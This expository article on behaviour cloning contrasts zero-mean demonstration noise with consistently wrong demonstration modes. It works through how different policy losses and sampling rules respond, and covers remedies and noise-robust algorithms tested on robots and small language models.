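# Consistently wrong demonstrations in imitation learning and how they differ from random noise

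## Behaviour cloning and two kinds of bad demonstration

Imitation learning trains a machine by example. A computer records a person performing a task, and a training procedure fits a model that reproduces the performance. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily put into code, such as threading a cable tie or keeping a car on the road. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, among the first successes. ALVINN drove a vehicle across North America using a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units. Today, large-scale robot control relies mainly on imitation, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026).

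A model trained by behaviour cloning copies its demonstrations, including the bad ones. Some bad demonstrations vary randomly around the right way of doing the task, a little to the left in one recording and a little to the right in the next. Others all make the same mistake. Random errors largely cancel out with enough recordings, but consistent errors don't, and a minority of them can be enough to make a robot repeatedly fail at the same place.

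### From recordings to a policy

A demonstration is a recording of one performance of a task, stored as a sequence of observations (the machine's sensor readings), each paired with the action the demonstrator took at that moment. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical recording system, a two-armed robot called ALOHA. The operator controls it by teleoperation, moving a pair of small "leader" arms by hand while a pair of larger "follower" arms copies the movement. Fifty times a second, the system stores the followers' joint positions and four camera images as the observation, and the leaders' joint positions as the action. A task takes 8 to 14 seconds, so one demonstration holds 400 to 700 observation-action pairs. For most tasks the team recorded 50 demonstrations, around ten minutes of motion.

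Behaviour cloning turns these recordings into a policy, a model that maps an observation *o* to an action *a* or to a probability distribution over actions. It splits each demonstration into (*o*, *a*) pairs, pools them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write this as maximising the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all pairs, where π is the policy. If the model outputs a single action, training usually minimises the squared distance between that action and the recorded one instead. The same method applies to a language model that learns from worked examples, with the text so far as the observation and the next word or word-piece as the action.

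Neither formula has a term for whether the task succeeded, so a pair from a demonstration that knocked the cup over counts as much as a pair from one that set it down well.

A policy's success is measured only after training, through rollouts. A rollout is one run of the finished policy on a robot or in a simulator, and the success rate is the fraction of rollouts that reach the goal within the time limit. Training loss is a poor proxy for the success rate. In simulated manipulation tasks, Park and Levine kept training policies long after their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting. Success generally did not fall, and the policies with the lowest held-out loss did substantially worse than the final ones. Rollouts are therefore needed to support a claim that a remedy has repaired a policy.

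### Why errors compound

In ordinary supervised learning, one wrong prediction does not affect the next input. A robot, however, works in a loop, where each action changes the scene it observes next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, organise their whole survey of the field around this loop. Suppose the arm carries a cup slightly too far to one side. The cameras now show a scene that appears in no demonstration, because every operator kept the cup on course. The policy's next action is likely to be worse than the last, and the cup drifts further off course, a process researchers call compounding error.

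Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visited, its expected number of mistakes over a task of *T* steps can reach *T*²ε, because a first mistake can come at any step and lead to mistakes at every step after it. With 500 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the bound allows 25 mistakes per rollout, compared with an expected 0.05 if no mistake led to another. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert supply the right action for each state the policy reached, adds those pairs to the data and trains again.

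*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that error need not grow with the length of the task if training uses the log-probability loss above, the model family can represent the expert exactly, and the total reward stays within a fixed range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) counters that a learner cannot match the expert as closely as such proofs assume when actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint positions, and the expert is deterministic. In the paper's worst cases, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies can avoid this exponential growth, which is one argument for the designs described below.

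All of this theory concerns failures to copy the demonstrations. Consistently wrong demonstrations are a different problem, because a policy that reproduces the error has copied its data correctly. Foster and colleagues explicitly do not assume that their expert is optimal, and they guarantee only that the policy will do about as well as the demonstrator. If a quarter of the demonstrations topple the cup, a perfect copy of the demonstrators will topple it about a quarter of the time.

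### The policies in use

The simplest policy is a regression network, which returns one action for each observation. It is quick to train and run. It often struggles when an observation has several valid actions, as *MARS Policy* (2026) points out, though such ambiguity tends to arise only at certain moments in a task.

Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) along with ALOHA. From one observation, the policy predicts a chunk of future actions, which the robot can carry out before the policy takes in a new observation. Averaged over four simulated settings, success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. During training, an extra input called the style variable captures differences between one human performance and another. At run time the system fixes that input at zero, so the same observation always yields the same chunk. The loss is the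 absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions instead of its square, which affects how much a minority of demonstrations influences the policy.

A diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise. During training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to a recorded action sequence, given the observation and the corrupted sequence. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts until an action sequence remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task of pushing a T-shaped block, in which the robot can go round the block on the left or right. The policy took both routes across rollouts but kept to one within each rollout.

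Vision-language-action models also take instructions in words. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025) starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web. It takes in camera images, joint positions and a command such as "put away the dishes", and a smaller component called the action expert generates the chunk of actions. The action expert uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion. It learns the direction that leads from noise to a real action.

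A diffusion or flow policy trained on both a right and a wrong way of placing a cup may keep the two separate, blend them or drop one, so the outcome has to be measured for each policy. The evidence that such policies preserve every strategy in their data is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared them on common benchmarks and traced their advantage to step-by-step computation with some randomness, not to their capacity for representing several strategies. Lazzati and colleagues found no significant variety of strategy in the diffusion policies they trained.

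### One cup, two defects

Suppose the task is to carry a cup to a target and release it there. In one flawed dataset, every operator aims for the target, but their hands shake, so the releases scatter around it. In another, most operators release the cup at the target, but a minority always release it at the same wrong point.

In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an example of the second dataset. It has 130 cup demonstrations on a real arm, of which 30 teach release at a displaced point. When the robot does this, the object topples. The researchers call the defect "mode-level, not noise" and exclude errors that average to zero from their study, reasoning that further training on good data works better in that case.

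A mode is one distinct, internally consistent way of doing a task, and the 30 demonstrations form a coherent wrong mode. Let *a*\*(*o*) be the right action at observation *o*. A shaky operator adds zero-mean noise, recording *a*\*(*o*) + *e*, where the error *e* averages to zero over the demonstrations that pass through *o*. In a coherent wrong mode, some fraction of the demonstrations record a different action *b*(*o*), which is nearly the same each time.

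The average error has to be zero at each observation, which is stricter than being zero over the whole dataset. If operators release too far left whenever the cup starts on the left and too far right whenever it starts on the right, their errors cancel overall, but a policy trained on the data still learns a consistent mistake at every starting position. Zero-mean noise can still be correlated in time. A hand that has drifted left may stay left for half a second, as long as other hands drift right at the same place.

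Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, makes a similar distinction in a simulated pick-and-place task. Bedi separates subtle perturbations, described as roughly zero-mean wobble on top of correct behaviour, from a structural error in which the gripper opens while the arm is still carrying the object. This matches the definition above closely but not perfectly, because the subtle group includes demonstrations cut off at about half their length, and a missing ending has no opposite error to cancel it.

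Two fractions describe how much of a dataset is bad. The contamination share is the fraction of all demonstrations that are defective, here 30 of 130, or 23%. The local share is the fraction of demonstrations near a given state that are defective, and it changes as the task goes on. While the arm reaches for the cup and lifts it, good and bad demonstrations look alike and the local share stays near 23%. At the branch point, the actions begin to differ while the states are still similar. This stretch makes up only 8.6% of the frames in the bad demonstrations in the cup data. The two groups then separate, and almost every recorded example above the displaced release point is bad.

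Much of the variety in demonstrations is harmless. One operator may grasp a cup by the rim and another by the side, and both deliver it successfully. When Zhao and colleagues had one person pass a piece of tape from gripper to gripper, the hand-over happened at a different place in every recording. In the data, a second good grasp and a release that is consistently off target each appear as a group of recordings that agree with each other and differ from the rest. Only their outcomes distinguish them, and the training loss doesn't take outcomes into account.

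A single freak demonstration is a separate case. If an operator sneezes and drops the cup in one of 130 recordings, that recording looks very odd, but it makes up less than 1% of the data and no other recording shows the same mistake. Bedi notes that, in general, finding unusual demonstrations and finding harmful ones are separate problems. The odd recording may still do some harm. Park and Levine suspect that heavily trained policies follow the nearest recorded stretch of motion, and if they are right, a rollout that begins close to the motion recorded during the sneeze could repeat the drop.

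### Where the defects come from, and the remedies

Zero-mean noise comes mostly from the operator's hands and the hardware. Teleoperation passes hand tremor on to the robot, although Zhao and colleagues noticed that the weight of their leader arms damped small vibrations. Cheap arms add further errors. The follower arms in ALOHA, for example, are accurate only to 5–8 millimetres.

Demonstrations form a coherent wrong mode only when the cause of the error repeats. An operator who has misunderstood where the cup belongs will steadily put it in the same wrong place every time. Bedi lists two automatic causes. Scripted controllers sometimes fail, and a script with a wrong coordinate fails identically on every run. Robots can also generate their own training data, with a program deciding which attempts count as successes. If that program checks only that the gripper has let go of the cup, it will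 accept every attempt that releases the cup in the wrong place. We cannot tell from the two studies how common these errors are, because Li and colleagues deliberately contaminated their data and Bedi injected defects into 40% of the demonstrations.

A policy that has learned from good and bad demonstrations together is a contaminated policy. Retraining it costs more as models and datasets grow, which is why researchers look for cheaper repairs. The evidence covers five remedies, and all except curation require someone to know already which demonstrations are bad:

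- Curation scores every demonstration and drops the low-scoring ones before training.
- A clean retrain repeats the original training recipe without the bad demonstrations, and it serves as the reference for every other remedy.
- Clean fine-tuning trains the contaminated policy further, on the good demonstrations only.
- Redirection edits the policy's weights so that at the branch point it takes the right mode instead of the wrong one.
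- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the bad demonstrations, so that the policy predicts them worse.

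## What fitting does to noise and to a second mode

In this example, *n* demonstrations pass through the same observation, just before the arm lets go of the cup. The right release point is 0. Every operator's hand shakes, so each recorded release point has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A share *p* of the operators also aim at the wrong place, a distance Δ away. Where a policy trained on these *n* actions releases the cup depends on which loss training minimises and on how the policy produces an action.

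### Squared error gives the average

At this observation, a network trained on squared error looks for the number *c* that minimises the sum of (*c* − *a*ᵢ)² over the recorded actions *a*ᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero makes *c* their average. A share *p* of the actions centre on Δ and the rest on 0, so the average lies at *p*Δ, give or take what remains of the shaking. Independent errors partly cancel in an average and leave a variance of σ²/*n*. The expected squared distance from the right action is therefore

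σ²/*n* + (*p*Δ)².

More demonstrations of the same kind shrink σ²/*n* and leave (*p*Δ)² where it was. (The formula holds *p* fixed. If the number of wrong demonstrations varies by chance, a further *p*(1 − *p*)Δ²/*n* appears, which also shrinks.)

If 30 of every 130 demonstrations are wrong, and Δ and σ are both 1, the fitted release point is off by 0.23 on average, whatever the value of *n*. An error in a single recording, such as one caused by an operator's sneeze, moves the average of 130 recordings by less than 0.01. Going from 130 to 520 demonstrations halves the standard error, σ/√*n*, from 0.088 to 0.044, but only reduces the expected squared error from 0.061 to 0.055. Without the wrong demonstrations, the expected squared error would fall by three quarters. The bias exceeds the standard error once there are 19 demonstrations.

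Whether an offset of 0.23 matters depends on the task. It is harmless when the target is a wide saucer. But when half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the obstacle. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on driving, makes the general point that the average may not match any action a demonstrator took. It adds that a finite network may in practice fit one of the modes instead, so the formula describes an ideal fit.

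*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) comes close to a direct test. In its task, a simulated arm picks up an object and raises it to a target. The training data were 10,000 observation-action pairs from an expert controller, and the researchers corrupted a fifth of the observations and, independently, a fifth of the actions. Behaviour cloning with squared error succeeded in 45.4% of rollouts when the offsets clustered around both +0.4 and −0.4, but in 8.8% when they all clustered around +0.4. The share of corrupted data and the typical size of the offset were the same in both cases.

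The experiment differs from the cup data in that it scattered the corruption over single time steps and applied it to sensor readings too. This resembles a miscalibrated instrument more than a group of operators with a shared mistake. It also shows that zero-mean noise can do substantial damage in a dataset of this size. The success rate was 44.4% with Gaussian noise, and cleaning the data before training raised it to 90.5%. Part of the damage probably came from the corrupted observations, which the formula above doesn't cover.

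Bedi gives the same explanation for the simulated pick-and-place task, where averaging removes the wobble but not the early opening of the gripper.

### Medians, samples and likeliest actions

Some policies instead minimise the sum of the absolute differences |*c* − *a*ᵢ|. Moving *c* slightly to the right brings it closer to each action on its right and takes it further from each action on its left by the same amount. The sum therefore stops falling when half the actions lie on each side, which makes *c* the median. ACT trains this way, as does the recipe in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) for adapting OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. *LEEVLA* (2026) gives filtering noise out of the demonstrations as a reason for this choice.

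The filter also works on a coherent wrong mode, as long as the mode is a minority and is well separated from the right actions. When the 130 release points are sorted, the 30 wrong ones are together at the far end, so the median falls between the 65th and 66th of the 100 right ones. If σ is 0.1, the median is off by only 0.04, while the average is still off by 0.23. If σ is 1, as in the calculation above, the two groups overlap so much that the median is off by 0.21 and offers almost no protection. Once more than half of the actions are wrong, the median falls among them, and the policy goes to the wrong place every time.

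ACT may not follow this rule. During training, its style variable can encode whether a demonstration is right or wrong, so the action it produces with that variable fixed at zero may not be the plain median. Gao and colleagues note that predicting actions in chunks improves coordination over time but does not prevent averaging.

A generative policy produces a probability distribution and draws an action from it. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which the policy does best by matching their frequencies. If 23% of the demonstrations near an observation are wrong, about 23% of the actions drawn there will be wrong. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for whole tasks. The policy's behaviour at each time step follows nearly the same distribution as the demonstrators', provided that low-level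 controllers hold the robot to its planned path and some noise is added to the observations both in training and at run time. The theorem allows several modes and places almost no restriction on the demonstrators, so it also covers mistaken ones.

Sampling does not remove the shaking. One draw has an expected squared error of σ² + *p*Δ², which is 1.23 in the example, compared with 0.061 for the average. The restoration experiments are consistent with this. On data with zero-mean noise, a diffusion policy succeeded in 25.8% of rollouts and plain squared-error cloning in 44.4%. On the cleaned data, diffusion did better, succeeding in 97.4% of rollouts compared with 90.5% for cloning.

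A person who starts round an obstacle on the left stays on the left, because each action depends on the ones before it. A policy that sees only recent observations may draw "left" for one chunk of actions and "right" for the next. Block and colleagues describe a robot that oscillates in this way until it hits the obstacle, and Gao and colleagues warn that a policy able to represent several strategies can still switch between them midway.

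Finally, a policy can take the single most probable action, as a language model does when it always outputs the likeliest next word. With a fixed list of options, the policy picks the more common of two actions recorded in similar situations. With continuous actions, it picks the point where the recorded actions are densest, which can fall in the smaller group if that group is tight enough. For two well-separated bell-shaped groups in one dimension, a group of 30 wrong actions has a higher peak density than a group of 100 right ones if its spread is less than 0.3 times as large. If the action has seven dimensions, such as six for the hand's position and orientation and one for the gripper, a spread 16% smaller in each dimension is enough. A script with a wrong coordinate produces nearly the same action every time, so it could easily meet that condition.

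The table gives the release point under each rule, where 0 is the right point and 1 is the wrong one. The values leave out the shaking and apply when both groups are equally tight.

| How the policy produces its action | 23% of nearby demonstrations wrong | 60% of nearby demonstrations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average (squared error) | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Median (absolute error) | 0 | 1 |
| Random draw | 1 in 23% of draws, otherwise 0 | 1 in 60% of draws, otherwise 0 |
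| Likeliest action | 0 | 1 |

### How a minority becomes a local majority

An overall contamination share of 23% doesn't rule out the right-hand column, because fitting happens separately in each region of the data and bad demonstrations may be spread unevenly. Suppose the cup starts in one of five zones on the table, with 26 demonstrations recorded for each zone. If every zone has six bad demonstrations, the share is 23% in each, and a policy that returns the median always releases the cup in the right place.

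Now suppose the operator who misunderstood the task recorded mostly in the far corner. That zone has 20 bad demonstrations out of 26 (77%), and the other four zones have ten between them, so the overall share is unchanged. The median policy now fails on every rollout that starts in the far corner and on none that start elsewhere. If the cup starts equally often in each zone, the policy's failure rate rises from zero to 20%. A policy that samples still fails in 23% of rollouts, but most of its failures are now in the corner too. The averaging policy misses by 0.77 in the corner and by about 0.1 elsewhere.

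Adding far more good data in the other four zones would lower the overall share of wrong demonstrations but leave the corner unchanged. The overall share is therefore not enough to predict how a policy that picks the median or most likely action will behave. Where wrong demonstrations are the local majority, no one can tell from the recorded actions alone that they are wrong.

### Three sources of error

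These examples take for granted which demonstrations count as "near". Jia, Zhang and Manchester (2026), in *Behavioral Denoising*, make the idea precise. They study policies whose output is a weighted combination of stored actions, Σ *g*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, with weights *g*ᵢ that add up to one. Each stored action comes with a history *z*ᵢ, the observations and commands that preceded it, and the robot's current history is *z*. The yardstick is a smooth rule κ that gives the expert's action for any history. Their Proposition 2 says that the policy's action differs from κ(*z*) by at most

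*L*‖*z* − ζ‖ + (*B*/2) Σ |*g*ᵢ| ‖*z*ᵢ − ζ‖² + ‖Σ *g*ᵢηᵢ‖,

where ζ is the weighted combination of the stored histories, *L* limits how fast the expert's action changes with the history, *B* limits how sharply the rule bends, and ηᵢ is the gap between a stored action and the action the rule would give for the same history. Each part of the sum has its own cause:

- The first-order error, *L*‖*z* − ζ‖, arises because the combined recordings describe a slightly different situation from the one the robot is in. It disappears if the weights reproduce the current history exactly.
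- The curvature error, the part with *B*, arises because an average of actions from different places is wrong when the rule bends between them. If the rule is κ(*z*) = *z*², recordings at *d* and −*d* average to *d*², although the right action midway between them is 0.
- The noise error, ‖Σ *g*ᵢηᵢ‖, is what the recorded actions themselves got wrong, weighted in the same way as the actions.

Hand tremor and a second way of acting both contribute to the noise error, but only the tremor can average out. If the deviations are independent with mean zero and variance *s*², the expected squared noise error is *s*² Σ *g*ᵢ², which is *s*²/*n* with equal weights on *n* recordings and *s*² with all the weight on one. When some demonstrators act in a second way, their deviations all point in the same direction, so they pull the action towards the second way in proportion to the weight on those recordings,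 however many recordings there are. With equal weights the pull is *p*Δ, as before.

Jia and colleagues let κ describe one way of acting and count the others as deviations. Their proposition does not determine which way is right. If κ described the release that topples the cup, the proposition would still hold, with the 100 good demonstrations counted as the deviations.

The bound also shows why the effective *n* is usually far smaller than the dataset. Averaging over many recordings cancels more noise, but keeping the curvature error small requires putting most of the weight on the few closest ones. If a policy in effect averages its five nearest demonstrations and σ is 1, the standard error is 0.45, about twice the bias of 0.23, so the shaking adds more error than the bias at any given spot.

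With few neighbours, bad demonstrations can also form local majorities by chance. If 23% of the demonstrations are bad and they are scattered at random, at least three of the five nearest will be bad in about 8% of places. With three neighbours, a majority will be bad in about 13% of places, and with a single neighbour, that neighbour will be bad in 23%. A median policy that draws on a handful of recordings will therefore have some bad spots even without a careless operator in the corner.

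### Policies that replay recordings

With a single neighbour, the policy replays the nearest recording. A perfectly trained diffusion model would do something close to this. For a finite dataset, the exact formula for the ideal noise-removing step is a weighted average of the stored examples, with more weight on those closer to the current noisy guess. As the noise falls to zero, one stored example takes all the weight. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, use a slightly smoothed version of this formula directly, also favouring recordings whose observations resemble the current one. Their policy needs half a second of preparation on a task for which they trained a neural diffusion policy for over four hours.

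According to Jia and colleagues, a closed-form policy of this kind returns approximately one stored action. If all recordings start with equal weight, it picks recording *i* with a probability proportional to exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*‖²/2τ²), where a smaller τ favors nearby recordings more strongly. The sum of these probabilities over the bad demonstrations is an exact version of the local share. Suppose only two recordings are close, a good one at distance 1 and a bad one at distance 2. With τ at 1, the policy replays the bad one in 18% of draws. With τ at 0.5, it does so in only 0.25% of draws, so it almost always replays the nearest recording.

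Trained networks resemble this idealised policy in some respects. Mishra and Manchester found that both replay stored actions where data are sparse and blend them where several observations are similar. Both also got stuck in the same looping motion when pushing a T-shaped block from one part of the workspace. Their success rates match less well. The closed-form policy reached 80% on one benchmark and 29% on another, while a neural policy reached 93% and 96%. On three control tasks tested by Jia and colleagues, sampling stored actions succeeded in only 3 of 30 trials. Replay may explain much of what diffusion policies do, but probably not all of their skill.

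In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy on a real robot arm replays its training demonstrations. They recorded one demonstration of grasping a cup at each of 30 positions and trained a standard diffusion policy. When they put the cup between the recorded positions, the arm followed one of the four neighbouring demonstrations almost exactly instead of interpolating between them. When they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still output an action sequence from its training data, and with unfamiliar images it tended to fall back on the same one or two sequences. The team attributes this to training networks of over 100 million parameters on 50 to 200 demonstrations, and says that much larger datasets may produce different behaviour. Because each position had only one demonstration, the experiment could not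 show what a policy does when a good and a bad demonstration cover the same position.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested competing modes in an artificial task with four equally common right answers. A diffusion policy trained on 1,000 different observations with one action each gave only one of the four answers at any training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. When trained on ten observations with 100 actions each, it gave all four in even proportions. One action per observation was also enough to produce all four when there were 100,000 observations. Robot datasets typically resemble the first case, because a camera almost never records exactly the same scene twice.

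Results on standard benchmarks also suggest that a policy's sampled actions don't fall into distinct modes. *Much Ado About Noising* reports a test where the robot executes the average of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. If the samples fell into distinct modes, averaging them should sharply lower the success rate, but it fell only from 97% to 95% on the T-block task and from 80% to 76% on a task of hanging up a tool. Even with the robot on the T's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good, every sample went to the same side.

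The predicted failure pattern for a sampled policy therefore depends on how dense the data is. With dense data, the policy fails in about 23% of attempts from any given starting position. With sparse data, it either nearly always fails or nearly always works from a given position, depending on which recording is nearest, and the failure rate is about 23% only when averaged over many positions. Twenty trials from one position where it nearly always works would probably miss the defect. Failure rates measured on real arms may not match either prediction, since a trained network is neither a perfect sampler nor a perfect lookup table.

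### Beyond the branch point

Over a whole rollout, the robot's own actions change the local share. Before the branch point, the bad demonstrations do no harm because they contain the same movements as the good ones. If the policy takes the wrong mode at the branch point, the arm heads for the displaced release point, and the cameras soon show scenes that occur only in the 30 bad demonstrations. The local share is then close to 100%, so the average, the median, a random draw and the most likely action all give the same wrong movement. The policy follows the bad demonstrations to the end, and the cup topples.

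What the policy does in the short stretch at the branch point decides the outcome, even though most of the wrong-looking motion comes later.

Unlike with compounding error, the robot stays in situations that the demonstrations cover well. He and colleagues built a monitor that flags observations far from all the training data. It would probably not flag an arm moving toward the wrong release point, because 30 recordings show scenes just like the current one.

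An averaging policy may still return to the good path. At first it steers 23% of the way from the good path towards the bad one, so it is closer to the good recordings, and this matters more as the paths separate. Under the exponential weights above, the local share of bad demonstrations at the arm's position drops from 23% to about 9% once the paths are 2τ apart, and the average swings back towards the good path. In the far corner of the table, where 20 of 26 demonstrations are bad, the same weighting raises the local share from 77% to 91% and draws the arm towards the wrong point. The return also takes time, so if the gripper opens near the branch point, the cup lands wherever the average is at that moment.

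None of the 100 good demonstrations passes through the states on the wrong path, so no recording shows how to get back from there.

### Noise that teaches recovery

Random noise can supply such recordings if it enters at the right place. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to a person's commands during a demonstration, before the robot carries them out. The robot strays a little, the person steers it back, and training uses the commands the person intended. The dataset therefore contains off-course states paired with the right corrections. DART sets the amount of noise to imitate the errors that the trained policy is likely to make.

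In a physical test, four people taught a mobile robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object behind it, and DART improved performance by 62% on average over plain behaviour cloning. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during data collection. DAgger, which lets the learner act during training, ran policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator.

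*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) later proved that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, can prevent errors from growing exponentially with the length of the task. The demonstrator must be able to recover from moderate disturbances, but nobody has to retune the noise between rounds.

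In ordinary teleoperation, such as with ALOHA, hand tremor slightly corrupts the recorded actions that the policy learns to copy. It also pushes the robot slightly off course, and the operator's next movements show how to return. Averaging removes much of the noise in the recorded actions but keeps these corrections.

Noise injection does not help in this way against a consistently wrong mode, because the demonstrator corrects towards the same wrong goal. An operator who has misunderstood where the cup belongs will steer back towards the wrong place after every disturbance, and the trained policy will learn to do the same.

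## How much contamination a learner can tolerate

A learner can tolerate far more errors when they differ from one another than when they agree. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out limits for a demonstrator who knows the task but sometimes slips. The task has *H* steps, a length called its horizon. At each step, the demonstrator takes the right action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from an error distribution ν. The demonstrator carries out the wrong action, rather than just recording it, so it affects everything recorded afterwards.

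Foster and colleagues guarantee that the learned policy will do about as well as the demonstrator does with its slips, but here the learner has to do as well as the demonstrator would without them.

### Slips that spoil the rest of a recording

Suppose an operator carries a cup for 99 steps and releases it at the 100th. The operator has a 5% chance of dropping the cup at each step, and nobody picks it up again. The learner already knows how to carry the cup and is choosing between two release points. Only recordings in which the operator holds the cup for all 99 steps can show which one is right. They make up 0.95⁹⁹ of the total, or 0.6%, so a dataset of 130 recordings contains fewer than one on average. If the task has 500 steps, like a ten-second recording on ALOHA, about one recording in 130 billion is useful.

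Proposition 1 in the paper rests on a construction of this kind. Two policies agree until the last step, and any earlier slip leads to a dead end where they also agree. Theorem 6 shows that the damage is never much worse than this. For a demonstrator who, slips aside, always takes the same action in the same state, a version of behaviour cloning reaches error ε with a number of recordings of the order of

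log|Π| / (ε(1 − η)ᴴ⁺²),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Without slips, the count would not depend on *H* at all. These results hold even if the learner knows η and ν exactly.

The exponential growth matters only when slips are common relative to the length of the task. With a slip rate of 0.1%, 90% of 100-step recordings contain no slip. The lower bound also describes a worst case, in which no slip can be undone. If the operator can pick up the cup and carry on, the rest of the recording is still useful.

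### Asking about the learner's own attempts

The problem largely disappears if the learner can run its own policy and ask the demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches. The demonstrator still gives wrong answers at rate η, but they no longer cause the cup to be dropped. A learner that can carry the cup reaches the 100th step on every attempt. Each attempt yields one answer about the release point, and that answer is right at least 95% of the time, so a few attempts are enough to learn what to do there.

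By Theorem 7, for the same kind of demonstrator, noise in the answers multiplies the learner's error by about 1/(1 − η)², regardless of the task's length. With 5% slips and 100 steps, the factor is 1.1, compared with about 190 for recordings.

DAgger collects answers in the same way, but uses them to correct the learner's own mistakes. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes and the learner's model family can represent the demonstrator, asking the demonstrator is no better in the worst case than learning from recordings.

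The paper's algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), starts with equal weights on all candidate policies. In each round it acts according to the weighted mixture, queries the teacher about every state it visited, and raises the weights of the policies that best predict the answers after accounting for the known noise. It returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. Theorem 8 guarantees error ε after roughly *H*² log|Π| / ((1 − η)²ε²) rounds. This guarantee is weak for short tasks. Ignoring constants, with 100 steps, 5% slips and a target error of 0.1, the formula for recordings gives a smaller number than NAIL's, but at 500 steps NAIL's number is smaller by a factor of more than 50,000.

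### When nobody knows how the demonstrator errs

In practice the learner doesn't know η and ν, so the same data can have more than one explanation. If 77% of releases are at one point and 23% at another, the demonstrators may be aiming for the first point and making mistakes, or using both on purpose. Sriraman and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assuming that each state has only one right action. They also assume that ν gives any single action a probability of at most ρ.

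Under these assumptions, the right action appears with probability at least 1 − η, and any particular wrong action with probability at most ηρ. The right action is therefore sure to be the most common one if 1 − η > ηρ, which is the same as

η(1 + ρ) < 1.

| Largest share of the errors that fall on one action (ρ) | Error rate below which the right action stays the likeliest |
|---|---|
| 1 (every error is the same) | 50% |
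| 1/2 | 67% |
| 1/10 | 91% |
| 1/100 | 99% |

A coherent wrong mode belongs in the first row. The cup data are well within the limit if the bad demonstrations are spread evenly over the tabletop. In a corner where most demonstrations are bad, the data exceed the limit, and asking the same operators more questions would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

A second algorithm, NAILGUN, needs only upper limits on η and ρ. It gives each policy a weight, which it multiplies by a fixed factor each time the policy agrees with the teacher, and it always takes the action whose policies have the most total weight. Where two policies disagree, the right one matches the teacher more often, so its relative weight grows. The number of rounds the guarantee requires does not depend on the horizon, but it grows as 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))² as η(1 + ρ) approaches 1. At an error rate of 45%, this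 is about 100 times as many rounds as without noise if every error is the same (ρ = 1), and about three times as many if ρ is 1/100.

The condition helps only a learner that picks the most common action, not one that draws its actions at random. It also assumes that actions are discrete. When they are continuous, a tightly clustered minority of actions can form the densest group, so the 50% limit can be too generous for a policy that picks the densest point.

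### Two tests with language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas by training one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the first test, small models added 31 digits, writing the running total modulo 7 (the remainder after division by 7) after each digit. At each step the teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random digit instead of its own answer. After the first wrong total, everything it wrote was random.

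Only about 8,800 of the teacher's 3 million worked examples (about 0.29%) were free of errors. Behaviour cloning on these examples failed to learn the task. Two practical versions of NAIL, which use ordinary gradient training instead of weights on a list of policies, reached perfect accuracy.

Standard on-policy distillation, in which the teacher also gives feedback on the student's output, failed too. It samples each digit from the student's probabilities, and one bad digit makes all the teacher's later feedback useless. NAIL instead always uses the student's most likely digit.

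Behaviour cloning performed better when the sums were shorter and the errors fewer. In some intermediate settings it learned faster with a little noise than with none, which the researchers compare to the benefit of deliberately adding noise, as in DART.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a version with 270 million. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its temperature from 1 to 4. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The teacher's accuracy fell from 59.89% to 0%, and its answers often turned into random characters.

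Students trained on the noisy teacher by behaviour cloning or standard on-policy distillation also scored 0%. One version of NAIL raised the student's score above its original 9.09%. The paper's main text describes the other version as ineffective, but an appendix reports that it also passed 9.09%.

A student can learn from a teacher that gets every problem wrong if the errors come from raising the temperature. This flattens the probabilities of the next word without changing their order, so the most likely word at each step stays the same. The errors are scattered over a large vocabulary, which corresponds to the bottom of the table above.

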